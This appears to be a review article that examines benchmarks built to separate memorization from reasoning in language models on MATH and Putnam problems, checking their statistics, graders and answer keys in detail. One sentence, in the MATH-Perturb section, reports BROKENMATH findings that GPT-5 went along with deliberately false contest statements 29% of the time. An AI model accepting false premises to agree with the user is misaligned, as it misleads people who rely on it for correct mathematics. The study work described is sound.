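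The program changes the labels and the required number of digits, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When ten digits are required, most labels have five digits. The product of two such labels has nine or ten digits, and the solver has to work out which for each pairing of an even label on the first spinner with a label on the second. The method is the same, but the easy task of listing small products has become a long series of estimates with large numbers. A model that isn't allowed to write down its working is at a particular disadvantage.

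The program can also generate contradictory problems. It always describes the first spinner as having "four equal sections", but after choosing four labels, it adds between zero and five more. The answer key divides by the number of labels, while a solver who relies on the word "four" would divide by a different number. If each number of extra labels is equally likely, five snapshots in six contain this contradiction, and the chance that all three snapshots were free of it is about 0.5%.

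GPT-4 solved the original but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three snapshots, the reply it had been instructed to give when it didn't know an answer. Srivastava and colleagues infer that its correct answer to the original was spurious. If the snapshots contained the contradiction, declining to answer was reasonable and reveals little about how GPT-4 had solved the original. But the printed code may differ from the code that produced the snapshots. The SIXTEEN listing, for instance, has a stray colon that would stop it from running.

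The two printed programs show that writing a program by hand does not guarantee a sound problem, even when it is chosen as an example. Two programs are too few to show how common such faults were among the 2,060.

### Answering without working

The prompts are the most important limitation that the team acknowledge. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its own models, reports that GPT-4 scored 52.9% on MATH with four examples in the prompt, twice the 26.0% it scored in this study. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4, but most of the difference probably comes from the prompting and grading. Asking a model for an answer without working makes calculation harder but not recall, so a larger share of the correct answers is likely to come from memory. Srivastava and colleagues expected step-by-step prompts to reduce the gap, and planned to measure by how much once they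 had converted all of MATH.

Claude 2.1 and Mistral's models often wrote out their reasoning step by step despite the examples, and the grading software handled this badly. Their scores therefore partly reflect how well they followed a format.

Besides rejecting unevaluated answers, the grader could mark a reply wrong for writing "g(x) = 3 − 2f(x)" where the key had only "3 − 2f(x)", or for showing the steps of a sum before the final 363. These errors count against the snapshots rather than cancelling out, because the study includes a problem only if the model's answer to the original matched the key. A later mismatch in form can therefore only count as a loss.

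Correcting the key could have the same effect. One original problem asks for the area between two circles in square inches, and its key includes "square inches" after 99π. Some models' answers matched this key, but none matched when the team tested a corrected version. A model would produce this result if it had memorized the key or if it always wrote out the units.

The team also acknowledge that some snapshots contained excessively large numbers. They considered these rare, but difficulty can rise well before numbers reach ten digits. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Shrestha and colleagues in which models did worse as the numbers in problems grew. The team did not know whether the models behind developers' services could use a calculator or received hidden instructions, either of which could change the gap.

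For these reasons, 58% and 71.5% are not safe estimates of the share of GPT-4's correct answers that came from memory. In the study, GPT-4 answered without writing out its working, and of the varied problems it had solved once, it failed most in at least one of three further attempts. By 2025, when models routinely wrote out long solutions, the strongest of them lost little accuracy on MATH problems with changed numbers.

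### What became of the project

Srivastava and colleagues promised three new snapshots every quarter, full coverage of MATH, and similar versions of GSM8K and two programming benchmarks. There is no sign that they carried out the larger plan. Their paper was still in its first version in February 2026, two years after it appeared, and it is unclear whether they ever added later snapshots to their online repository.

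Other researchers used the published snapshots, mostly to test training methods. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models on solutions written by either a smaller or a larger model, with the same amount of compute for both. The smaller model's solutions gave better results on MATH. This advantage held on Functional MATH for Gemma-7B, with a relative gain of about 6% on both tests, but for the larger Gemma2-27B, a gain of 4.3% on MATH mostly disappeared. Bansal and colleagues did not calculate reasoning gaps.

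Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Executable Functional Abstractions*, still using a November and a December snapshot, apparently those of 2023. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to the MATH training problems. It then scored 24.3% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 original test problems, and 26.8% and 26.5% on the two snapshots. These scores don't rule out a drop, because the sets contain different problems. The converted problems are those that models of 2023 could already solve, so they should be easier on average, which could hide a real drop. The model's scores on the original versions of the converted problems would show whether there is one.

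Results for stronger models are scarce. LLM Stats' *FunctionalMATH*, a public leaderboard, has only two entries, 64.6% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 53.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. GPT-4's 10.8% is far lower, but it counts only problems solved in all four versions, out of all 5,000 in MATH. The leaderboard doesn't give scores on the original versions of these problems, so the gap between the two can't be calculated.

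Later projects tried to remove the method's main drawback, the months of manual work. *ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write programs for problems from GSM8K and MATH, kept the programs that reproduced the original answer, and used them to produce new questions. Models again scored significantly lower on the new questions. Khan and colleagues had a language model write many candidate programs for each problem, then used automatic tests to reject any program that didn't run, never changed its values, gave two answers for the same values, or got the original answer wrong. After five rounds of training on its own successful programs, the model's pass rate on level 5 problems was 79%.

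None of these tests checks the answer to a new version, and three of the five printed programs give wrong answers to most of their new questions. One that passed the tests is based on a problem that gives two conditions on a number x and asks for the remainder when x² is divided by 20. The program draws new conditions each time but always uses x = 52, which fits only the original ones, so it gets the original answer, 4, but its answers to new questions are unrelated to the conditions. A second program varies the size of a rectangle but keeps the area of a triangle inside it fixed at 2, and a third rounds its answers down to whole numbers.

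Khan and colleagues also used their programs to search for variants that GPT-4o got wrong after solving the original, and found some even among the easiest MATH problems. With answer keys like these, some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

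## Putnam problems with new names and new constants

Two projects from 2025 alter problems from the Putnam, which are harder than those in MATH. Most models of that year still failed more than half of the Putnam problems. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, wrote programs to alter 100 problems and scored only the final answer. PutnamGAP, by Hao and colleagues, has five altered versions of every Putnam problem from 1938 to 2024, including those that ask for a proof. Models did worse on the altered problems in both projects, but the headline figure from each is a poor measure of how much the alteration itself lowered scores.

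### A last step that makes the answer checkable

Many Putnam problems ask for a proof, or for all the cases in which something holds. Gulati and colleagues collected 522 problems from 1938 to 2023 and added a short last step to 221 of them, so that every problem has a single number or formula as its answer.

One of the 221 problems asks for every positive integer n such that, for each integer m coprime to n, some permutation of the numbers 1 to n, applied twice, multiplies each number by m modulo n. The answer is n = 1 and every n that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The benchmark instead asks for the sum of the first k such integers, which begin 1, 2, 6, 10. The k − 1 terms after the 1 add up to 2(k − 1)², so the sum is 1 + 2(k − 1)², or 2k² − 4k + 3.

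The extra step is easy for anyone who has found the set, but it changes the test slightly. A model that has memorized the published answer must calculate something before it gets credit. But a model no longer has to prove anything. It could try small values of n, spot the pattern and add up the terms, which would earn a human contestant very little credit.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, gave a correct answer to one problem without proving it. The problem asks for the largest m such that 2n ordered numbers between −1 and 1 can satisfy a certain set of m equations. Its argument was that there are 2n unknowns and the ordering takes away some of their freedom, so m = n. Nothing in that argument rules out a value between n and 2n. GPT-4o got another problem right by assuming, without giving a reason, that the shape with the smallest area is a rectangle. Guesses like these would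 still work with new variable names, and perhaps with new constants, so a model can do well on the variants without being able to write a Putnam solution.

On the full set of 522 problems, o1-preview got 219 right (41.9%). GPT-4o scored 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16%, and most of the small downloadable models less than 10%.

Gulati and colleagues also looked for a way to score the working without human graders. Their *teacher-forced accuracy* feeds a model the reference solution and counts how often it correctly predicts the next token. A model that has memorized the reference solution will predict it very well, a serious drawback for problems that have been on the web for decades. The metric is also only loosely related to solving the problems. The base version of Google's Gemma 7B had the highest value, 0.784, but solved 4.6% of them.

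### The hundred variations

The team wrote programs that generate new versions of 100 of the 522 problems. Of these programs, 37 change the constants, and the other 63 change only the variable names. The team also reworded the problem statements.

The printed example of a constant change is about *growing spirals*. A growing spiral is a path on a grid that starts at (0, 0) and goes east, north, west, south, east and so on, with each leg longer than the one before. The original problem takes the grid points whose coordinates both lie between 0 and 2011, and asks how many of them cannot be the end of a spiral with at least two legs. With N in place of 2011, the points no spiral can end on are:

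- (0, y) for y from 0 to N, which is N + 1 points;
- (x, 0) and (x, 1) for x from 1 to N, which is 2N points;
- (x, 2) for x from 2 to N, which is N − 1 points;
- (x, 3) for x from 3 to N, which is N − 2 points.

They add up to 5N − 2, which is 10,053 for the original N = 2011 and 23,398 for the printed variant, where N = 4680. A model that remembers the solution only has to redo one line of arithmetic. The change also removes a hint about the source, since 2011 was the year of the contest.

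The 63 renaming variants keep their original answers, so a model that had memorized those answers would lose points only on the other 37 problems. Memorized answers can therefore explain a drop of at most 37 points, and the drop would be that large only if the model had solved the original versions of all 37 from memory.

Gulati and colleagues tested each model in five rounds, with a new snapshot and a new attempt at the 100 originals each time, and averaged the results. This is average scoring, so inconsistency alone doesn't produce a drop. These are some of the results:

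| Model | Originals | Variants | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% | 8 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 24% | 9 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | 8 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% | 1 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 19% | 7% | 12 | 63% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B (base) | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7% | 7% | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 6% | 7% | −1 | −17% |

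Of the 21 models in the full table, 18 did worse on the variants, two did equally well and one gained a point, for an average drop of 4.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same as GPT-4o on the original problems but lost almost nothing on the variants.

### Where the 19.6 points come from

The abstract reports a much larger drop for o1-preview of 19.6%, or 46.8% in relative terms. These figures imply a starting score of 41.9% (19.6 / 0.468), which is o1-preview's score on all 522 problems. That is the wrong baseline, because the variants come from 100 selected problems on which o1-preview scored 51%. Even with the right variant score, a comparison with all 522 problems would mix the effect of altering problems with the effect of selecting them.

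The variant score doesn't match either. A drop of 19.6 points from 41.9% leaves about 22%, but the table has 43%. GPT-4o's variant score is 22%, so someone may have copied the wrong row, but that is a guess. The abstract of Gulati and colleagues' final version, on the official proceedings page, has the same figures.

The results section gives a third set of numbers, with declines of 37.5% for the distilled Qwen-32B model, 36% for GPT-4o and 17% for o1-preview. The first two come from dividing the drop by the score on the variants (9/24 and 8/22). Dividing by the score on the originals, as is usual, gives about 27% for both. The 17% for o1-preview matches neither calculation exactly (8/43 is 19% and 8/51 is 16%), perhaps because of rounding. The results section also lists 37.5% as the steepest drop, although the distilled Llama model in the same table lost a far larger share of its score.

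An earlier version of *Putnam-AXIOM* was about half the size, with 236 originals and 52 variations. Gulati et al. reported that o1-preview scored around 30% lower on those variations than on the corresponding originals. With 100 variations, the relative drop is 16%. Some of that difference may be luck, given how few problems the first version had.

The best estimate of o1-preview's drop is therefore 8 points. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many problems the model lost and how many it gained, which the table doesn't show. A paired test gives p ≈ 0.008 if it lost eight and gained none, but p ≈ 0.12 if it lost 14 and gained six. Averaging over five rounds removes some of the random variation, so the evidence for a real drop may be stronger than in the second case. According to the abstract, the paper's 95% intervals don't overlap for o1-preview and ten other models, but these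 intervals come from the five rounds and so leave out the uncertainty from having only 100 problems.

It would also help to know how the losses divide between the two kinds of variant. If renaming made no difference, all eight points that o1-preview lost came from the 37 problems with new constants. At its average rate, it would have solved about 19 of those problems in their original form, so it would have lost roughly 40% of those 19. If the losses were spread evenly over the 100 problems, only about three of the eight points would come from problems with new constants, where remembered answers could explain the loss.

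### Five versions of every Putnam problem

PutnamGAP separates the two kinds of change. Hao and colleagues scanned four books of Putnam problems and solutions, turned the scans into text with formula-recognition software, and added the problems since 2017 with the MAA's permission. This gave them 803 proof problems and 248 calculation problems, or 1,051 originals. They then used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to help make five variants of each, for a total of 6,306 questions including the originals.

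Four of the five are renaming variants, which replace a variable such as x with:

- a descriptive phrase, such as populationDensity;
- a string of unrelated words, such as walnutVioletTerrace;
- a misleading mathematical term, such as primeFieldOrder for an ordinary real number;
- a garbled string, such as xcQ7h2ZfRw9v.

o3 proposes the names, and an ordinary program rejects any that the problem already uses and makes the substitution. Constants such as π keep their names. Hao and colleagues argue that such variants are correct by construction. That is nearly true, but variables can look like words. In a follow-up experiment, they renamed variables in solutions that models had written, and replacing the parameter a also replaced the English article, so that the text spoke of "coefalpha randomly chosen point". A question would suffer in the same way if its renaming map matched an ordinary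 word.

The fifth version, the *kernel variant*, is meant to keep the method and change the numbers or objects. o3 starts from the official solution and goes through five stages:

1. It breaks the solution into claims and records which claims follow from which.
2. It replaces each claim with a general label for the method used, such as "square always ≥ 0".
3. It picks a new object to start from.
4. It works through the solution again with the new object, keeping the order of the labels.
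5. It writes a question to which the end of the new solution is the answer.

For example, the inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab) can become a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac). The old proof still works with b + c in place of b, since (√a − √(b + c))² is never negative. The same procedure, run with a Gemini model in a trial outside the Putnam, changed the MATH congruence 617n ≡ 943n (mod 18) to 73n ≡ 293n (mod 24). In both versions the solver subtracts one side from the other and cancels common factors. The smallest positive n changes from 9 to 6.

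These two examples fit the idea of a constant change quite well, but other variants change much more than the constants. A 1938 problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made from a cylinder and two cones. Its kernel variant has a single cone and a different rule about which surfaces to paint. The broad plan is the same (write the area and volume as formulas, eliminate a variable, differentiate, check the endpoints), but the final equation is new, and nothing in the procedure prevents it from being harder to solve.

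Each model had one attempt at each question. GPT-4o graded the replies against a reference solution, strictly for proofs and more leniently for calculations. Graders from Anthropic and Google agreed with it on at least 49 of 50 sample solutions, so the choice of grader probably matters little. The reference solutions for the kernel variants are a bigger concern because o3 wrote them, and an error in one could lead GPT-4o to mark a correct reply wrong.

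### What the changes cost

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025. The table has the originals as a percentage and the changes in points:

| Model | Originals | Descriptive | Unrelated words | Misleading | Garbled | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.8 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5 | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
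| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | −0.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −15.2 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| Mean of all 18 | 28.3 | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

The abstract gives different figures for o3, with 49% on the originals and drops of 4 points for renaming and 10.5 points for kernel variants. These seem to be left over from an earlier set of results. The table has the figures that Hao and colleagues use in their analysis, including a separate score for each kind of variant.

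Descriptive names barely lower accuracy, even though they break an exact match with the training text as thoroughly as garbled names do. If models needed the exact wording to retrieve a solution, both should lower accuracy equally. The extra loss from garbled names more likely comes from the difficulty of reading and copying long meaningless strings. In a pilot on 100 garbled problems, o3's accuracy rose from 48% to 58% when the prompt told it to restore clear names first. This result supports that explanation but is suggestive at best (p = 0.077). These results don't rule out that models remember the solutions.

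Renaming variables also lowers scores outside the Putnam. Hao and colleagues renamed variables in 159 MATH problems from levels 4 and 5 and tested six models. Scores fell in all 12 comparisons, eight of them significantly. GPT-4.1 nano's score fell 21.4 points with garbled names. On the Putnam it had fallen only 2.2 points, but the model had solved just 8.8% of the original problems, so its score had little room to fall.

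The larger drop on PutnamGAP's kernel variants is also consistent with the results from Putnam-AXIOM. If simple renaming doesn't affect accuracy and new constants lower it as much as they did for o3, a set with new constants in 37 of 100 problems should produce a drop of about 5 points, compared with the 8 points o1-preview lost.

### How much is chance

Hao and colleagues put more weight on another measure: of the original problems a model solves, the share it fails after a change. For the median model, this share is 40% under renaming and 70% on kernel variants. These figures can make the decline look worse than it is because they exclude problems that a model solves only after the change.

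Under descriptive names, the 18 models failed a pooled 30% of the problems they had solved in the original form. They had solved about 28 of every 100 originals, so they lost about 8.5 per 100, but their average score fell by only 0.8 points. They must therefore have solved nearly 8 per 100 that they had failed before. The similar size of the losses and gains suggests variation from run to run.

A loss rate of about 30% is therefore a more sensible baseline than zero. The rate rises to 36% with garbled names and 57% with kernel variants, again pooled over the models. Kernel variants clearly have an effect beyond chance, but the effect of renaming is much smaller than it appears from the raw 40%.

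Another experiment supports this. Hao and colleagues took problems that four of the models had solved in the original form but failed after a change, and gave them the changed versions again without any help. The models solved between 23% and 27% of the renamed problems and 16% of the kernel variants.

In the pooled results, the loss rate is higher on kernel variants than under renaming, by 24.5 points for proofs and 22.1 points for calculations. A model can't get credit for a proof by recalling a final number, so remembered answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, though models could still be recalling proofs.

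### What the failures look like

Hao and colleagues call a failed reply a *collapse* if it has fewer than 200 characters or is less than a quarter as long as the model's successful solution to the original problem. Most models rarely collapse, but Claude Opus 4 did so in 63% of its failures under misleading names, against 2% under descriptive ones. If it lost problems at the average rate, these short replies would account for about 6 points, more than its whole drop of 4.8. Grok 4's collapse rate also spikes, to 35%, when the names are strings of unrelated words. Hao and colleagues interpret this pattern as a model abandoning the problem. Formatting failures could also explain it, because the prompt required the whole solution in JSON, a structured data format that long mathematical text can easily break.

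In the remaining failures, which the paper calls *drift*, the model writes a full solution that goes wrong. Under renaming, the failed solutions share fewer words with the model's earlier solution than the successful ones do, even after a program restores the old variable names. This held for all 18 models and all four kinds of name. It isn't very surprising, since two correct arguments will usually resemble each other more than a correct and an incorrect one do.

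To see what the models were missing, Hao and colleagues gave them the opening of the reference solution, cut off at the first equation. On renamed problems, recovery rose from about 25% to between 35% and 44%, depending on the kind of name. Giving a model the opening of its own earlier solution made no significant difference. In a dozen cases they read closely, the useful openings tended to specify a method or the form of the answer, which suggests that the models had more trouble finding a plan than translating the symbols.

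On kernel variants, recovery rose from 16% to 23%, which was not significant, and the paper concludes that such hints rescue failures under renaming but not kernel failures. The data do not fully support that conclusion. The hint helped in 15 kernel cases and hurt in 6, a ratio of 2.5, compared with 90 and 28 for renaming, a ratio of 3.2. The ratios are fairly close, and the kernel test had less than a fifth as many cases in which the hint changed the outcome. Trying the same hint on original problems that a model had failed would also be useful. If it rescued a similar share, the effect would have little to do with renaming.

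### Ten verdicts from one model

To keep out faulty kernel variants, five copies of o3 judge each draft. If any copy rejects it, o3 suggests a correction and the judging starts again. A draft passes if all five accept it in two consecutive rounds within the 15-round limit.

Hao and colleagues calculate that a faulty draft has almost no chance of passing. Let ε be the probability that one judge accepts a faulty draft. Passing takes ten wrong verdicts, five in each of two rounds, and 15 rounds contain 14 consecutive pairs, so

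> probability that a faulty draft passes ≤ 14 · ε¹⁰

With ε = 0.04, this is below one in ten billion.

The exponent 10 is justified only if the ten verdicts are independent, but they all come from the same model, with the same instructions, reading a proof that the same model wrote. If 2% of all faults are mistakes that o3 reliably overlooks, all ten judges will miss them, and one faulty draft in fifty will pass however many judges are added. Hao and colleagues list the use of a single model family as a limitation but still describe the results as statistically safe from errors in the generated problems.

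The value of ε comes from an audit of 25 rejected variants, in which the auditors found one wrong decision. Such an audit can show how often the judges reject a sound variant, but not how often they accept a faulty one. Measuring that would require giving the judges variants with known faults or checking a large number of accepted variants. The sample is also so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 20%.

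The loop's record doesn't fit the assumptions very well either. If each judge had a 4% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound draft, independently of the others, about a third of sound drafts would draw at least one objection in ten verdicts. Only 64 of the 1,051 drafts, or 6%, drew one. So either wrong objections are much rarer than 4%, or the judges tend to agree for reasons other than being right. All 64 passed after corrections, and the procedure discarded nothing. For comparison, the human experts who checked the AIME variants in *VeRA* at first turned down a quarter of those with a deliberately changed calculation.

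A manual check of 10% of the accepted variants is better evidence. It found no substantive errors in about 105 problems, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. If 3% of the kernel variants were unsolvable as written, o3 would lose about 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 2.4. A quarter of the variants would have to be faulty to explain o3's whole drop, and a fifth to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The manual check would probably have caught a rate that high. Faulty variants would also make every model lose roughly the same share of the problems it had solved, but the actual shares range from 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

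### Sound but harder

None of the o3 judges was required to check whether a variant was as easy as its original. Harder variants would be enough to cause o3's 12.9-point drop if they put a quarter of the problems it had solved out of its reach.

Hao and colleagues later looked into this. They showed a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 1,051 pairs with both reference solutions, in random order and without saying which problem was the original. It rated 537 pairs as equally difficult, 487 kernel variants as harder and 27 as easier. On the 537 equal pairs the average drop was only 3.4 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.8. The results for the other pairs follow roughly from the overall averages:

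| Pairs | Number | Originals | Kernel variants | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally difficult | 537 | 21.5% | 18.1% | 3.4 |
| Harder or easier | 514 | about 35% | about 19% | about 17 |
| All | 1,051 | 28.3% | 18.3% | 10.0 |

The models did about equally well on both groups of kernel variants but not on the originals, because the rewriting mostly added difficulty to problems that had been relatively easy. If every pair had shown the same absolute drop as the pairs of equal difficulty, the overall drop would be a third of its published size. If every pair had shown the same relative drop instead, it would be nearly half.

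This estimate depends on one model's assessment of difficulty, and no people attempted both versions. The easier originals may also be the better-known ones, in which case memory would contribute to the 17 points. Hao and colleagues therefore claim only that harder variants don't explain the whole drop. A second check supports this claim, with a drop of 5.6 points in 333 pairs where neither the question nor the solution had changed much in length.

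On the 537 pairs of equal difficulty, the most harmful kind of renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points, and kernel variants lowered them by only 1.4 points more. The paper nevertheless concludes that current models are weakest at carrying a plan over to a new mathematical setting. Its results would support that conclusion better if the gap were wider on these pairs.

### Newer models and older contests

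Hao and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 originals and their variants. Of the 76 problems with usable replies to both versions, it solved 57% in the original form and 33% as kernel variants; 24 problems were solved only in the original form and 6 only as variants. Its accuracy fell by 11.8 points with garbled names, while the other three kinds of name had no significant effect. In three runs on the same sample, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 19.5 to 26.4 points lower on kernel variants than on the originals.

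These drops are larger than any in the main study, but they don't show that newer models are more fragile. The 95% interval for V4-Pro's drop, about 11 to 37 points, includes o3's 12.9, and the sample may have an unusually high share of difficult variants. Testing o3 on the same 100 problems would settle the question. The repeated runs show that the kernel drop isn't due to chance in a single attempt.

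Hao and colleagues also tested a mathematical agent, Intel's DeepMath, which can write and run Python code. On 40 problems, its accuracy fell from 27.5% to 20% on kernel variants and to as low as 15% under renaming. With so few problems, none of the differences was significant.

The archive covers more than eight decades, but Hao and colleagues don't break results down by year because topics and difficulty have also changed over time. That's a fair objection to comparing scores across years, but a weaker one to comparing drops, since each drop compares originals with their own variants. The greater obstacle is the lack of new problems. For a model with a training cutoff shortly before December 2024, only the 12 problems from that month's contest would be unseen, too few to measure a drop.

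The average kernel drop was 12.1 points on the 518 archive problems that Putnam-AXIOM had already included and 7.7 on the other 533. The shared problems had wider exposure, but this may not explain their larger drop, because Gulati and colleagues had chosen them for being able to end in a single answer. Models fail fewer calculations than proofs after a change, and they may also solve more calculations to begin with, which would leave more points to lose.

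## Small edits that call for a different solution

A model that has learned a method by rote can still solve variants with new names or constants, but it should fail on hard perturbations, which need a different method. In MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues pair each hard perturbation with a variant that the original method still solves. Models lost far more accuracy on the hard perturbations. But these problems are also more difficult, so the loss doesn't by itself show that the models were applying memorized methods.

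### Two variants of each problem

Twelve PhD students altered 279 level 5 problems from MATH by hand, writing two variants of each. For the first, the *simple perturbation*, they usually changed a constant, but sometimes they asked for a related quantity or added a condition that doesn't affect the method. For the second, the *hard perturbation*, they sometimes raised the degree of a polynomial, which makes it harder to factor, or relaxed a condition so that a solution has to cover more cases.

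Both variants had to have a new answer and stay close to the original wording. To measure closeness, Huang and colleagues used a model that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, then found the nearest of the 279 originals to each variant. This was nearly always the problem the variant came from, even for hard variants. A solver that relies on resemblance should therefore tend towards the original solution. Hard variants are still sound problems, whereas Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BROKENMATH*, deliberately made contest problems false to test whether a model would object. GPT-5 went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

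A second annotator checked every answer. The team also reviewed each problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key and found the key right every time, so errors in the key can't explain o1-mini's drop.

### Simple and hard drops

The study tested 18 models, most of them from 2024. The models wrote out their working but had no tools. The table shows how many points their scores dropped from those on the original problems.

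| Model | Originals | Simple | Hard | Drop, simple | Drop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −0.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 6.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 26.5 |
| Mean of all 18 | 54.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% | 2.5 | 19.9 |

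The abstract reports drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both measured from the simple variants to the hard ones. This comparison is reasonable because both sets were new when the models were tested, but it makes Gemini's drop 3.6 points smaller than o1-mini's. Measured from the original problems, the difference is 1.4 points. The stated range for all models, 10% to 25%, also fits the comparison with simple variants, except for one weak model whose score was already too low to fall much. Measured from the originals, the drops range from 5 to 32 points.

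The drop on the hard variants is much too large to be chance. o1-mini solved 263 originals and 219 hard variants, a net loss of 44. It failed 56 hard variants after solving the original or the simple variant, so at most 56 problems went from solved to failed, and at most 12 went from failed to solved.

The strongest models lost almost no accuracy on simple variants. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the gaps of 58% to 80% on Functional MATH and attribute the difference to newer models being more robust. Some of the difference comes from Functional MATH's strict scoring and from prompting models to answer without showing their working.

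### Problems that models may train on

Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the MATH training set and 115 from the test set, which developers should leave out of training. The annotators altered both groups in the same way. If a model's accuracy drops more on variants of the training problems than on variants of the test problems, exposure to the training problems is a likely reason.

| Model | Source of problems | Originals | Simple | Hard |
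|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | training | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath-13B | test | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | training | 45.1% | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | test | 24.3% | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| o1-preview | training | 88.4% | 87.8% | 73.8% |
| o1-preview | test | 87.0% | 87.8% | 70.4% |

MetaMath-13B is a small model trained on rewritten versions of MATH's training problems. It solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 6 originals and 9 simple variants. Harder numbers or awkward wording in the variants would have lowered its scores on both sets, so most of its success on the training problems must have come from having seen them.

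Few other models show such a stark difference between training and test problems. Averaged over all 18 models, the drop on simple variants is 4.2 points for training problems and 0.1 for test problems. Without MetaMath, the average drop for training problems is 3.0. o1-preview's score barely changes on either group. Comparing the two groups only partly controls for memorization, because the test problems have also been on the web since 2021. A model that had seen both groups equally often would show no difference between them.

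On the hard variants, by contrast, the three strongest models drop by an average of 14.8 points on training problems and 15.7 on test problems, so having trained on a particular problem seems to matter little. Memorized methods could still cause the drops, because a model can learn a method from one problem and misapply it to another.

### Two wrong answers

In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table, and the goal is to find the probability that three of them chosen at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three in a row (one for each person who could be in the middle), so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

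In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first presenter has to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the three must again sit in a row, but now with the second presenter in the middle. There are 10 · 9 · 8 = 720 ways to pick the presenters in order. Any of the ten people could be in the middle, and their two neighbours can go first and third in two ways, so the probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

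Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three had to sit in a row but did not account for their order, and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times. The model answered correctly in 10 runs and made this kind of mistake in three of the other 10.

The other example starts from the equation ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The task is to find all integers n, and the only one is 5. The hard variant is ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2, and it asks for the *smallest* n. The original solution treats even and odd n separately, which no longer helps. A solver now has to write n = 3k + r, with a remainder r of 0, 1 or 2, and the equation becomes

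> ⌊2kr/3 + r²/9⌋ = 2

With r = 0, the left side is 0. With r = 1, k has to be 3 or 4, so n is 10 or 13. With r = 2, k would have to lie between about 1.17 and 1.92, and there is no integer in that range. The smallest solution is 10.

o1-mini found both 10 and 13 and gave both as its answer. It did this in 5 of 20 runs and was right in the other 15. Huang and colleagues count this as memorizing the desired outcome, because the original asks for all values. But o1-mini had solved the new equation correctly, with three remainders instead of two, so its method was sound. It misread or forgot the last part of the question. Memory of the original could cause that, and so could a general habit of listing every solution, since most equations in textbooks ask for them all.

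The first example is open to a similar doubt. Someone who has never seen the original problem but overlooks the words about order will also answer 1/12. Ignoring the altered condition always leaves the original question, so carelessness would also produce the original answer.

### Were the methods memorized?

The annotators were told to make hard variants that need "harder problem-solving skills", so any model or person should do worse on them. The large drop on these variants therefore can't settle whether models rely on memorized methods, but three other pieces of evidence suggest that they do.

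The most direct evidence comes from reading wrong solutions. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors per model and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization, meaning that the model kept an assumption, technique or goal from the original problem. The rest were ordinary failures such as algebra slips, missed cases and unjustified claims. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, at 19% to 64% for o1-mini and 9% to 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

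Huang and colleagues focused on hard variants that a model failed despite solving one of the easier versions. There were 56 for o1-mini and 115 for Claude. If the shares attributed to memorization hold for all of these, it accounts for about 22 failures by o1-mini and 29 by Claude, or 8 and 10 points of accuracy. That would be about half of o1-mini's drop in accuracy on the hard variants and two-fifths of Claude's. Huang and colleagues expect memorization to be the next bottleneck as other errors become rarer. On these figures, it accounts for a larger share of errors in o1-mini, the stronger model, but is not more frequent.

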